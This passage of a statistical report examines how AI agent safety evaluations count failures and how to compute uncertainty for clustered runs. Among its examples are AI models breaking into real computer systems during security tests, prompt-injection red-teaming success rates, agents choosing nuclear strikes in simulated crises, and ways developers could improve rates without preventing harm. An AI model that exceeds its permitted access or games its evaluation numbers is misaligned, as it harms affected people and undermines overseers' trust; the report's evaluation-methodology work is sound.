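Evaluators also have to decide whether a failed attempt counts. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open models access to a simulated bank with a $1,000 limit per transfer. The software blocked forbidden transfers in one setting and allowed them in another. On requests that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. Yu and colleagues conclude that counting only completed harm hides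 many attempts.

The two rates do not describe the same runs, because a violation could be completed only where the software allowed it. The denominators are also unclear. The study had 50 runs for each model, type of request and setting, but 41% of 50 is not a whole number. The paper gives a total of 100 for this comparison, which matches the two settings combined.

If Llama broke the limit in 41 of the 50 runs in each setting, 82 of the 100 runs would contain a violation and 41 would contain a completed one. The completion rate would be half the attempt rate only because the software blocked transfers in half of the runs. In the other half, Llama would have completed a violation 82% of the time (own arithmetic). This reading is uncertain because the paper attributes its 82% figure to the blocked setting alone, but the published figures are only weak evidence that the model often tried and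 failed.

Attempts are better evidence of what an agent tends to do, while completed harm is better evidence of what the whole system, including its safeguards, lets through. The difference matters most when agents differ in ability. In OpenAgentSafety, the sandbox test in which many tasks failed before any danger arose, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it also counted unfinished attempts as unsafe. They separately used a script to check whether the agent had done actual damage, such as deleting a file or leaking a document.

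| Measure | GPT-5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Judged unsafe, tasks that reached the risky point | 53% | 73% |
| Judged unsafe, all tasks | 34% | 41% |
| Damage found, tasks that reached the risky point | 52% | 32% |
| Damage found, all tasks | 34% | 18% |

By the judge's verdict, o3-mini was the worst of the seven models and GPT-5 was among the three best, but GPT-5 had the highest rate of actual damage and o3-mini had the lowest. The rates over all tasks are this report's own calculations.

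GPT-5 was also the more capable agent. It handled 40% of all tasks correctly, compared with 17% for o3-mini, and reached the risky point more often. When it behaved unsafely, it was also more likely to complete the harmful action. The script found damage in 73% of the tasks in which the judge rated GPT-5 unsafe, compared with 35% for o3-mini (own arithmetic). Greater ability can therefore make an agent look safer if it recognises more dangers, or more dangerous if it completes more of the harmful actions it attempts.

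Both methods miss some harm. The scripts cannot detect harms such as abusive messages, and in 14% of the risky tasks, the judge rated GPT-5 as safe although the script had found damage. If a task counts as unsafe whenever either method flagged it, the unsafe rates over all tasks are nearly the same, at 43% for GPT-5 and 45% for o3-mini (own arithmetic).

The rate over all tasks describes an agent as it is now, including the tasks where it fails to log in. It poorly predicts the rate for a more capable version of the same agent. If o3-mini's successor reached the risky point in every task and then behaved as o3-mini did there, the judged rate would rise from 41% to 73% with no change in caution. This projection assumes that the risky points o3-mini never reached are as tempting as the ones it did reach.

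The denominator can also decide whether an agent passes a fixed limit. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the lowest safety score to systems with an unsafe-action rate of 20% or more. If an evaluator applied that limit to the damage found in OpenAgentSafety, o3-mini would exceed it when the rate is calculated over risky tasks (32%) but not over all tasks (18%).

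Almost any failure can look negligible when it is counted against a very large collection of records. After its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found the four incidents it already knew about, or one per 120 million transcripts. A first scan had flagged 9.2 million of the transcripts for signs of internet access, which gives a rate of one in 2.3 million (own arithmetic). Neither figure measures the risk that an agent breaks into a real system when a security test accidentally leaves it online, because the search also covered training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

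The collection also included logs of subagents, which work under another agent, so one team can add many transcripts to the total. If each member of a 1,000-agent team produced one transcript, and a single member broke into a hospital's network, the failure rate would be 0.1% per transcript and 100% per run.

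## How much evidence a set of games contains

When a team of 1,000 agents produces 1,000 transcripts in one run, those transcripts add much less evidence than transcripts from 1,000 separate runs would. Turns within a game have the same problem. In the simulated nuclear crises, the models took about 650 actions in 21 games, but each model was responding to its opponent's last action, and the scenario stayed the same throughout each game. An evaluator therefore learns less from the twentieth action of a game than from the first action of a new one.

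Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from independent units. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert described the error in field experiments in 1984. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants and gets confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

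*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) measured how much this can matter for turns. It tested whether measures of a chatbot's replies were associated with labels such as "manipulative", using 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 conversations. The tests found 65 significant associations when they treated turns as independent. Only 35 of these stayed significant after correcting for dependence within conversations, so 46% failed. Some of the 30 that failed may still be real, because the corrected test also detects fewer true associations. The share that fails also depends heavily on the data. It was at most 5% in three public collections of dialogue, and one of the four users in the 202 conversations supplied 79% of the turn pairs.

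### The clustered standard error

The standard error of a rate describes how far the estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the whole study. The usual formula assumes independent observations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a version from the social sciences for observations that come in groups, or clusters:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{k<l} d_{gk}\,d_{gl}}$$

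Miller applies it to test questions about the same passage of text, but a cluster can also be a game. Here $n$ is the total number of observations and $\hat{p}$ is the overall failure rate. The term $d_{gk}$ is the difference between observation $k$ in game $g$ and that rate, which equals $1-\hat{p}$ for a failure and $-\hat{p}$ otherwise. The first term, $SE^2$, is the square of the ordinary standard error, which for a rate is $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$.

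The second term accounts for dependence between observations from the same game. For each pair of observations in a game, it multiplies their differences from the overall rate, then sums these products. The factor of 2 appears because each pair contributes twice to the variance. A product is positive if both observations failed or neither did, and negative if only one failed. When outcomes within a game tend to match, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

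Suppose four agents play in each of ten games, and 4 of the 40 agent slots end in failure. The per-agent failure rate is 10%, with an ordinary standard error of 4.7 percentage points. If all four failures occur in one game, the clustered standard error is 9.5 points. If they occur in four different games, it is 3.9 points, which is below the ordinary standard error because the failures are spread more evenly than expected by chance (own arithmetic).

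The correction varies widely in Miller's real examples. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.1 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, another reading test.

### The design effect

The clustered formula needs the individual records. A rougher calculation needs only the average number of observations per game, $m$, and the within-game correlation, $r$. The survey statistician Leslie Kish called the result the design effect:

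$$\text{design effect} = 1 + r(m-1)$$

The effective number of observations is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. It equals the actual number of observations divided by the design effect. The nuclear study had about 31 actions per game. Nobody has published the correlation between actions in the same game, so the table uses several assumed values (own arithmetic).

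| Assumed $r$ | Design effect | Effective number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 650 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 260 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 41 |
| 1 | 31 | 21 |

With an $r$ of 0.2, the 650 actions contain about as much information as 93 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.6 times what the ordinary formula gives. Longer games would add little, because each game's effective number of actions approaches $1/r$, which is 5 here, as $m$ grows. The 21 games could therefore never provide more information than 105 independent actions. Doubling the number of games would double the effective number of actions.

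Even 93 is too high, because the formula assumes games of equal length, and longer games contribute more actions with overlapping information. To correct for this, $m$ should be the average number of actions per game, with each game weighted by its number of actions. Payne reports average lengths of 21.6 turns for open-ended games and 11.1 for games with deadlines, and two of the open-ended games lasted 40 turns. The weighted average is therefore at least 40 actions, which raises the design effect to at least 8.8 and lowers the effective number to at most about 74 (own arithmetic).

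The correlation can also differ between units in the same study. The two sides in a nuclear crisis crossed the tactical threshold together about as often as expected by chance, so the design effect for the 42 agent slots is close to 1. That estimate is rough because it rests on 21 games.

Measured correlations vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated an $r$ of 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. The score on 100 maths problems varied by 2.7 percentage points (one standard deviation) between repeated draws when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from only ten. The simple design effect predicted a large increase but underestimated its size by 13% to 21%, because it doesn't account for the problems being drawn from a limited pool.

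There is less evidence for interacting agents. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of one model discuss a budget in pairs for 30 rounds and gave them a personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted more than those of copies that received the same instructions but did not talk. Within a run, the correlation between agents' shifts ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. A correlation of 0.13 gives a design effect of 1.91, so eight agents provide about as much evidence as four independent ones.

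Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is a single replicate, however many agents it contains. This rule is safe for computing uncertainty, but their data do not show that eight agents provide no more information than one. Copies that wrote alone for as long as the others talked also showed about three quarters of the extra shift (this report's calculation), so conversation may not be the main cause.

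### An interval for 20 games out of 21

Counting games instead of actions removes the dependence between turns, but leaves a small sample. At least one side reached the tactical nuclear threshold in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. The textbook 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from 86% to 104%, although a rate cannot exceed 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this method for small evaluations. In their simulations, it was too narrow even with 100 data points, where its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. One alternative they recommend is the Wilson interval:

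$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of games and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The extra terms move the interval away from 0% and 100%, and have less effect as $n$ grows. For 20 of 21 games, the interval is 77% to 99%. A Bayesian interval with all rates equally likely beforehand gives the same range to the nearest percentage point. The more conservative "exact" method gives the 76% to almost 100% quoted earlier for these games (own arithmetic).

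### Games that share models and scenarios

The Wilson interval treats the 21 games as independent, but they involved only three models and seven scenarios. If a scenario makes nuclear use likely, it does so in every game that uses it. Suppose each scenario was used in three games, and the outcomes of those games had a correlation of 0.3. The design effect would be 1.6, so the 21 games would provide about as much information as 13 independent games, and the interval would widen to about 71% to 99% (own arithmetic).

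Whether to make this correction depends on the claim. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that a researcher must first define the population and ask whether it contains clusters that the sample does not, because correlation in the data alone can't settle the question. In their simulation, a random sample included members of all 100 groups in the population. Clustering by group gave a standard error of 0.100, when the correct one was 0.004.

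The interval of 77% to 99% is reasonable for a claim about how often these three models go nuclear in these seven scenarios, because the models and scenarios are fixed. It is too narrow for a claim about AI models in general, because the sample leaves out almost all of them and the relevant sample size is closer to three. The three models crossed the tactical threshold in 86%, 79% and 64% of their slots. If they were a random sample of models, a standard 95% interval for the average model would run from about 49% to more than 100% (own arithmetic). They were not, so even that interval has no firm basis.

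Even a larger panel of models is small by the rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters, which *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites in its test of cultural values in 20 models. The paper notes that with 11 to 20 models as the clusters, a statistical test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

### Resampling whole games

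The cluster bootstrap is a common way to handle grouped data. For the nuclear study, an evaluator would draw 21 games at random from the original 21, allowing repeats, keep every turn of each game drawn, and recompute the rate. The evaluator would repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Because the games stay whole, the evaluator does not have to assume anything about how turns within a game depend on each other.

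The evaluator still has to decide what counts as a whole unit. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) resamples single games when the agents have no memory of earlier ones, and whole runs of several games when events in one game can affect the next. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) averages all decisions within each pair of agents, then resamples the pairs.

Resampling misses part of the uncertainty when the resampled units are too small. To save compute, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) ran most conditions only once and resampled the agents. The resulting intervals reflect differences between agents in that run, but not variation between runs. For conditions with several runs, the study resampled runs first and then agents within them.

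The bootstrap also works poorly with few clusters, because it can only reuse what the sample contains. When 20 of 21 games went nuclear, it gives an interval of 86% to 100%, much narrower than Wilson's. If all 21 had, the rate would be 100% in every resample and the interval would have no width (own arithmetic). In Qiu's tests, bootstrap intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten maths templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one.

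Rare failures can also make a significance test unstable. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 test items to test whether models gave harmful answers more often in some contexts than in others. The standard test gave a p-value of 0.025, and a cluster bootstrap gave 0.18. The effect had the same direction in 99.5% of resamples, but a few resamples contained almost no variation in harmful answers, which made the bootstrap calculation unstable. The paper treats 0.025 as its main result. With 20 items and such different p-values, the evidence is better described as suggestive.

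*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) mentions the wild cluster bootstrap as an option when clusters are few or unequal. It keeps every cluster and randomly flips the sign of each cluster's deviations from the fitted model, whereas the ordinary cluster bootstrap can draw some clusters twice and leave others out.

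### Hierarchical models and borrowed correlations

A hierarchical model assumes that each game has its own failure rate and that these rates vary around an overall average. It estimates the average and the amount of variation together. If games appear to differ greatly, the precision of the estimated average depends more on the number of games and less on the number of turns.

Bowyer and colleagues tested a hierarchical model on simulated data with clustered questions. Of the methods they compared, only this one gave accurate intervals at every sample size, while Miller's clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. The test favoured the hierarchical model, though, because the simulated data followed that model's assumptions. A hierarchical model also cannot make up for having very few clusters. With only three AI models, for example, the data reveal little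 about how much AI models differ, so the result depends heavily on the prior, the analyst's initial assumption about that variation.

Evaluators can instead estimate the correlation from earlier results. Qiu took $r$ from separate data and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. These intervals contained the true single-attempt success rate 93% to 98% of the time, even when all the tasks came from one software project. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, that share fell to 76% with ten templates. Any-agent rates have the same "at least one" form, so a correlation estimated for single actions may not give reliable intervals for them.

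### When no failures occur

Zero observed failures do not imply a failure rate of zero. If each of $n$ independent observations has a failure probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero failures in 300 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%.

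The rule's result depends on what the evaluator counts as a trial. No model made a concession in the nuclear games. Counting this as 0 of 650 actions suggests that at most 0.46% of actions would be concessions, while counting it as 0 of 21 games suggests that up to 13% of games could include one. These limits are equivalent if the actions are independent, although the first sounds far stronger. A 0.46% chance per action gives a 13% chance of at least one concession over a 31-action game. If the actions are correlated and provide only as much information as 93 independent ones, the limit per action rises to about 3.2%, while the limit per game stays at 13% (own arithmetic).

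Similarly, Claude never reached full-scale nuclear war in 14 slots, but that record is compatible with a true rate of up to 19% per slot (own arithmetic). The calculation assumes that the slots are independent and that future crises resemble the tested ones.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a model on bad advice, which also made it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Blocking part of the model's internal activity during training reduced the rate of such answers from 27.7% to zero. Nadaf states that the unit of inference is the prompt rather than the individual answer, because answers to the same prompt are correlated. Where a finer unit would give a different result, the paper reports both results.

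None of the 2,100 answers to 83 prompts was harmful. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a harmful-answer rate of up to 0.14% if the answers are independent, but up to 3.6% if the prompts are the independent units. The answers came from only three random seeds. If each seed was a separate training run, three successes are compatible with the method failing completely in up to 63% of new runs (own arithmetic).

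### Which quantity, and how certain

The unit of counting determines both what a rate measures and how certain it is. Correcting the uncertainty does not fix a rate that measures the wrong thing. Schessl makes this point about resampling whole conversations, which changes the uncertainty of a result but not the quantity it estimates.

In the earlier example of 100 games, half of which stopped early because of a failure, the per-turn failure rate was 4.5%, with a 95% interval of 2.9% to 6.2% when standard errors are clustered by game (own arithmetic). That interval properly accounts for the dependence between turns, but the per-game failure rate was 50%. Every value in the interval would mislead someone who needs to know how often a game goes wrong, and running more games would only narrow the interval around 4.5%.

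In Nadaf's study, stating the unit of inference does not settle how much each prompt counts towards the 27.7%. Eight of the prompts had 50 answers per seed and the other 75 had four, so the eight supplied 57% of all answers. If the model gave harmful answers 40% of the time on the eight prompts and 11.3% of the time on the others, the rate over all answers would be 27.7%, but the average over prompts would be 14% (own arithmetic). Clustering by prompt would give a valid interval for either figure, but a reader would still need to know which figure the interval was for.

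## Which unit answers which question

The headline figures in these evaluations use very different units of counting. The table below pairs each figure with a reasonable alternative from the same records. The alternatives are this report's own calculations, except the 35% and the 27.2%.

| Case | Headline | Alternative | Headline makes the risk look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear crises | Tactical use in 95% of games | 76% of agent slots | Higher |
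| Two-player dilemmas | Best outcome missed in 39% of games | About 30% of choices uncooperative (four of the six games) | Higher |
| Shared resources, GPT-4o | Collapse in 47% of games | 23% of months lost | Higher |
| Bargaining, Qwen2.5-7B | Overspending in 11.8% of negotiations | 19.6% of negotiations with tight budgets | Lower |
| Red-teaming, 2025 | 100% of scenarios broken | 3.4% of attempts | Higher |
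| Red-teaming, later competition, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% of attempts | 35% of scenarios | Lower |
| Privacy in two-agent teams | Leak through any channel in 68.9% of runs | Leak in the final output in 27.2% | Higher |
| Sandbox tasks | Unsafe in 49–73% of tasks that reached the risky point | 30–41% of all tasks | Higher |

Six of the eight headlines give the higher figure, but the cases are not a random sample, so this is weak evidence that researchers tend to exaggerate.

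A change of unit can also look like progress. Across all models, attackers succeeded in 3.4% of attempts in the competition reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* and 3.2% in the later competition (own arithmetic). These rates are only roughly comparable, because the scenarios and the definition of success also differed. But a reader who compared the 100% success rate reported for the earlier competition with the 0.5% for the best model in the later one might think that agents had become far safer.

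### How failures turn into harm

The right unit depends on what happens after a failure. Safety engineers count events at several stages of an accident. *Risk Assessment*, by Haugen and Rausand, gives the examples of trains that pass a red signal, aircraft that crash, and the resulting deaths and damage. A false email between agents is more like a passed signal than a crash. El Yagoubi and colleagues similarly distinguish between an agent processing private data, an agent sending the data where they should not go, and an unauthorised person reading or exploiting them. Their leak rates measure the second of these, as a proxy for possible harm.

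Suppose four hospitals share a network, and each has an AI agent that should install a software update by a deadline. One round of updates is one game. Systems A and B each go through 100 rounds. In system A, exactly one hospital misses the update in 40 rounds, and none does in the other 60. In system B, no hospital misses it in 80 rounds, two do in 10 rounds, and all four do in 10 rounds. The per-agent rate of missed updates is 10% for A and 15% for B.

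| What a missed update does | What to count | A | B | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is enough to let an attacker into the shared network | Any-agent rate | 40% | 20% | A |
| Each one costs $1,000 in manual work | Average loss per round | $400 | $600 | B |
| Three or more overwhelm the support team | Rounds with at least three | 0% | 10% | B |
| Hospitals can exchange records only if all four run the same version | Rounds with a mismatch | 40% | 10% | A |

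When one failure is enough to cause the harm, as with a nuclear strike or a stolen password, the any-agent rate measures the risk directly, because further failures in the same game add little harm.

When harms add up, as with small overpayments, the evaluator needs the expected number of failures or the total loss. Forty missed updates cost $40,000 whether they occur in 40 rounds or in 10. If some failures cost much more than others, only the total loss is adequate, because a count gives every failure the same weight.

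A threshold harm, such as the collapse of a fishery, requires a score for the whole group, because the per-agent rate doesn't show whether failures happen together. If system B had spread its 60 missed updates over 60 different rounds, its per-agent rate would still be 15%, but the support team would have coped every time.

When success requires the agents' choices to be compatible, the evaluator has to specify which combinations succeed. The ten rounds in which all four of system B's hospitals missed the update count as successes in the last row, because the four outdated hospitals still run the same version. If exchanging records required the new version everywhere, one missed update would make the exchange fail, and the failure rate would equal the any-agent rate, which is 20% for B. For harms that require every agent to fail, like the crash in Chicken, the relevant figure is the all-agents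 rate, which is 0% for A and 10% for B.

Real failures often cause several kinds of harm at once, and the evaluator then has to put a price on each. Suppose each missed update costs $1,000, and any round with a missed update also leads to a breach that costs $L$. The average loss per round is $400 + 0.4L$ for A and $600 + 0.2L$ for B, so A is cheaper only if a breach costs less than $1,000. To decide which system is safer, the evaluator therefore needs an estimate of the breach cost as well as the records.

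### Individual and societal risk

Analysts of industrial accidents face the same problem and report individual and societal risk separately. Individual risk is the probability that an accident kills a given person during one year of exposure. Gexcon's *Societal Risk* (2024), a page in the software firm's manual, defines societal risk as the yearly probability that one accident kills at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people. Analysts plot societal risk as an FN curve, which shows the frequency $F$ of accidents with at least $N$ deaths.

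Suppose a chemical tank has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill everyone living beside it. Each neighbour's individual risk is one in 10,000 whether five people live there or 500. But an explosion could kill 100 people only if at least 100 live there.

*Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria*, a paper by the consultancy Primatech, explains why both individual and group risk are necessary. Group risk covers the population as a whole, but only individual risk shows whether some people bear an unfair share. The paper adds that people usually find one scenario with ten deaths less tolerable than ten scenarios with one death each. In Britain, Sir Frank Layfield, who headed the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable levels of both individual and social risk. The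 Executive responded with HSE (1988).

For agents, the equivalent of an FN curve is the share of games in which at least $n$ agents fail.

| Hospitals that miss the update | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| System B | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The curve starts at the any-agent rate and ends at the all-agents rate. Its points also add up to the expected number of failing agents. If $K$ is the number of agents that fail in a game,

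$$E[K] = \sum_{n \ge 1} P(K \ge n)$$

This holds because a game with three failing agents counts toward the points for $n$ = 1, 2 and 3. The sums are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and dividing by four gives the per-agent rates of 10% and 15%.

The curve does not show which hospital bears the risk. If the same hospital missed all 40 of system A's updates, its rate would be 40% and the others' would be zero, but the average would still be 10%. The comparison with industrial accidents is also imperfect, because individual risk describes victims and the per-agent rate describes the agents that fail. The two match only if each agent's failure harms its own user. A shopper who deals with ten selling agents is more likely to be cheated than any single agent's rate suggests.

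Widespread use of one model could raise societal risk without changing the average number of failures. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent with a 0.1% chance of a serious failure per day. The expected number of failures is one per day. If the agents fail independently, the chance of ten or more failures on a given day is about one in nine million. If they instead fail only through a shared flaw that some event triggers once in 1,000 days, that chance rises to one in 1,000, because all 1,000 agents fail on the same day.

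### Tendencies, dangerous systems and harm in deployment

Readers often use one percentage to answer three questions that need different evidence: how a model tends to act, how dangerous a particular system is, and how often harm will occur once people use it.

The best evidence of a model's tendencies is its own choices, counted per agent or per turn, excluding accidents and other agents' failures. Such a rate applies only to the kind of situation the researchers tested. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories about AI risks, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 both cooperated in 98% of games. When Cobben and colleagues showed the same model only the payoffs, both copies defected in practically every game. Averaged over 14 models, mutual defection occurred in 91% of payoff-only games. Payne draws a similar lesson from GPT-5.2, which behaved differently under deadlines, and argues that safety tests need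 to vary time pressure.

A system's danger depends on everything that affects the outcome, including its tools, safeguards, partners and possible accidents. For example, GPT-5.2's rate of full-scale nuclear war was 0% counting only its own choices and 14% with simulated accidents included.

To forecast harm in deployment, an evaluator also has to know how often people will use the system, and in what conditions:

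$$\text{expected harmful games per year} = \sum_c N_c\,h_c$$

Here $c$ is a type of game, including the kind of partner, $N_c$ is the number of such games per year, and $h_c$ is the share of them that end in harm. A multi-agent test estimates $h_c$, but $N_c$ has to come from data on actual use.

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. If that remains true, the expected number of nuclear wars they start by making such decisions is zero, even at a rate of 95% per game. A low rate can be more worrying if the system is widely used. Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a small attack success rate is a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day.

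Suppose 10,000 agents each read 2,000 outside texts a day, and one text in a million contains an attack as effective as the average attempt in the competition. Together, the agents would face 20 attacks a day. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, one attack would succeed about every ten days. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, 1.7 would succeed each day. But if Claude Opus 4.5 had 17 times as many users as Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models would have the same number of successful attacks (own arithmetic). Attackers might also concentrate on the most popular model, so usage could affect both the number and the quality of attacks.

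The mix of partners matters as much as the number of games. Suppose a company uses Claude Opus 4.5 in 10,000 encounters a year that resemble the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemmas. Mutual cooperation fails about 200 times if every partner is a copy of the same model, about 4,600 times if the partners are an equal mix of the other 14 models, and about 2,400 times if half are copies and half are from that mix (own arithmetic). The effect is smaller in the benchmark as a whole, where players reached the best outcome in 63% of self-play games and 57% of cross-play games, averaged over all models and games.

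### Does one unit always alarm and the other always reassure?

The any-agent rate grows with the number of agents and turns, and if one failure is enough for harm, that growth reflects a real increase in risk. But the rate is misleading for comparing games of different lengths. Suppose one system fails in 20% of 10-turn games and another in 50% of 40-turn games. If the risk per turn is constant, the first system would fail in $1 - 0.8^4$ = 59% of 40-turn games, so the second system is safer despite its higher published rate.

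The any-agent rate can also understate risk. Hospital system B's rate is half of system A's, even though B misses 50% more updates and is the only one that ever overwhelms the support team. The rate doesn't always grow with team size, either. If all agents fail in the same games, a team of 100 has the same any-agent rate as a team of two.

The per-agent rate reflects some interaction between agents, since a model may defect more often among hostile partners. But it leaves out how the agents' failures combine, so it can hide a disaster, such as one greedy agent in five emptying a lake.

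Counting per agent can also make a system look worse than it is. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast stood firm in about 40% of their slots in Chicken, but they crashed in only about 21% of games because the other copy often yielded (own arithmetic). In one of the fishing examples, 80% of the agents took too much, but the lake survived. The complaint that per-agent counts understate risk is therefore sound for harms that arise from a combination of choices, but these counts overstate risk when other agents compensate for the failure.

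### Better numbers without less harm

A developer can improve any of these rates by changing how the software divides the work or what the test contains. The table gives simple examples, all calculated for this report.

| Change | Number that improves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record each purchase as three turns (search, confirm, pay) when one purchase in ten breaks the budget | Per-turn rate | 10% | 3.3% |
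| Add six idle agents to a team of four in which one agent fails | Per-agent rate | 25% | 10% |
| Divide a 40-turn game into four 10-turn games, with a 5% risk in each turn | Any-agent rate | 87% | 40% |
| Let a single agent manage all four hospitals in system B | Failing agents per round | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Double a benchmark's size with games that every model passes | Share of games with a bad joint outcome | 39% | 19.5% |

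None of these changes prevents any failures. The hospitals in system B miss the same 60 updates whether one agent or four are responsible, and the 40 turns contain two expected failures no matter how the developer divides them.

Padding a game with uneventful turns lowers only the per-turn rate. Extra turns that carry some risk raise the any-agent rate, so a developer who wanted to lower that rate would shorten the games. Adding many clumsy attacks lowers the attack success rate. If 5 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 0.5%, but adding 4,000 attempts that all fail would reduce it to 0.1%.

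In AgentLeak, merging each two-agent team into a single agent would lower the any-channel leak rate from 68.9% to 43.2% but raise the final-output leak rate from 27.2% to 43.2%. If only a hospital's own staff can read the internal messages, the merged system does more harm despite its lower any-channel rate, because it leaks more often in final outputs.

An average over different games can improve while the worst outcome becomes more common, even if no one tries to manipulate the average. Cobben and colleagues tested whether contracts would help six models cooperate. They told each player that the other had signed a binding agreement to take the cooperative action. The share of games with the best joint outcome rose by 3 percentage points overall. But in Chicken, models that expected the other player to swerve often drove straight, and the share of games ending in a crash rose from 6% to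 38%.

Such tricks are harder if the denominator is the useful work a system does. Gexcon's manual measures the risk from transporting dangerous chemicals per kilometre and year, so a company cannot lower it by recording one journey as two. For the hospital agents, a comparable measure would be breaches per 1,000 patients treated. Splitting turns, adding idle agents or merging four agents into one would not change that number. A developer could still lower it by testing the system only in hospitals that attackers rarely target.

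## What a report should state

Regulators, customers and developers need different rates from the same evaluation. A report should therefore give several rates, or at least include the records readers need to compute the rates it omits. Some recent papers and guidelines already require part of this information, but most concern single agents or medical trials.

### Existing practice

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, state their unit of analysis and their weights. They tested 12 models as copilots in 73 simulated aircraft emergencies and ran each emergency three times. The unit is one complete run, which counts as unsafe if the model broke a safety rule at any point, even if it later corrected the mistake. Each emergency has equal weight in the average. Yuan and colleagues also tried giving equal weight to each of the 12 types of emergency, which reversed the order of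 4 of the 66 pairs of models. GLM-5.1 led GLM-5.2 by 7 points when each emergency had equal weight, but trailed by 1 point when each type did.

The captain in this simulation gives one instruction and then does nothing, so the model commits every violation. If a second model flew the plane, the same definition would produce an any-agent rate, and readers would also need to know which model broke the rule.

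*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports two rates, both counted per run. In each run, an attacking model has up to four turns to push an agent into doing something unsafe, such as closing a building permit while a fire inspection is still pending. One rate is the share of runs in which the agent used a tool the evaluators had marked as unsafe. The other is the share of runs that a language model judged unsafe after reading the whole record.

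The judged rate averaged 47.1% across 12 agents. Jia and colleagues call it the attack success rate but point out that this is not the term's usual meaning. A reader who sees only the number could compare it with the 3.2% in the later red-teaming competition, which is a rate per attempt. If each of the four turns in a run were an independent attempt, 47.1% per run would correspond to about 15% per attempt (own arithmetic). Both rates cover only the target agent, so they give no way to combine the failures of several agents.

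*EAIR* (2026), a study of agent teams in companies, gives counts with its rates. The agents disclosed information in 70 of 90 runs (77.8%, with a 95% interval of 68.2% to 85.1%). Another of its tests used a single contract, so its interval, 55.8% to 68.0%, does not cover the variation between contracts.

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) argue that agent studies should publish their scores together with the records of their runs, the rule that turns those records into a score, and a list of what that rule leaves out. They examined 50 popular software repositories for training and testing agents, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score.

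They also re-analysed published records to show what readers can learn from such data. In one safety test, 4,855 answers looked safe as text, but in 1,002 of those cases (21%) the agent had used a forbidden tool. Their format includes which agent took each action, so readers could compute per-turn, per-agent and any-agent rates. But authors can follow the format and still report only one of these rates.

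Medical researchers have had rules about naming the unit for longer. The CONSORT guidelines list what the report of a randomised trial should contain, and an extension covers cluster-randomised trials. Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues present this extension in *Consort 2010 statement*. They ask authors to state whether each objective and outcome concerns the individual or the cluster, and to give the number and size of the clusters and the correlation within them. The title should also identify the trial as cluster randomised, so that a large number of patients does not mislead readers.

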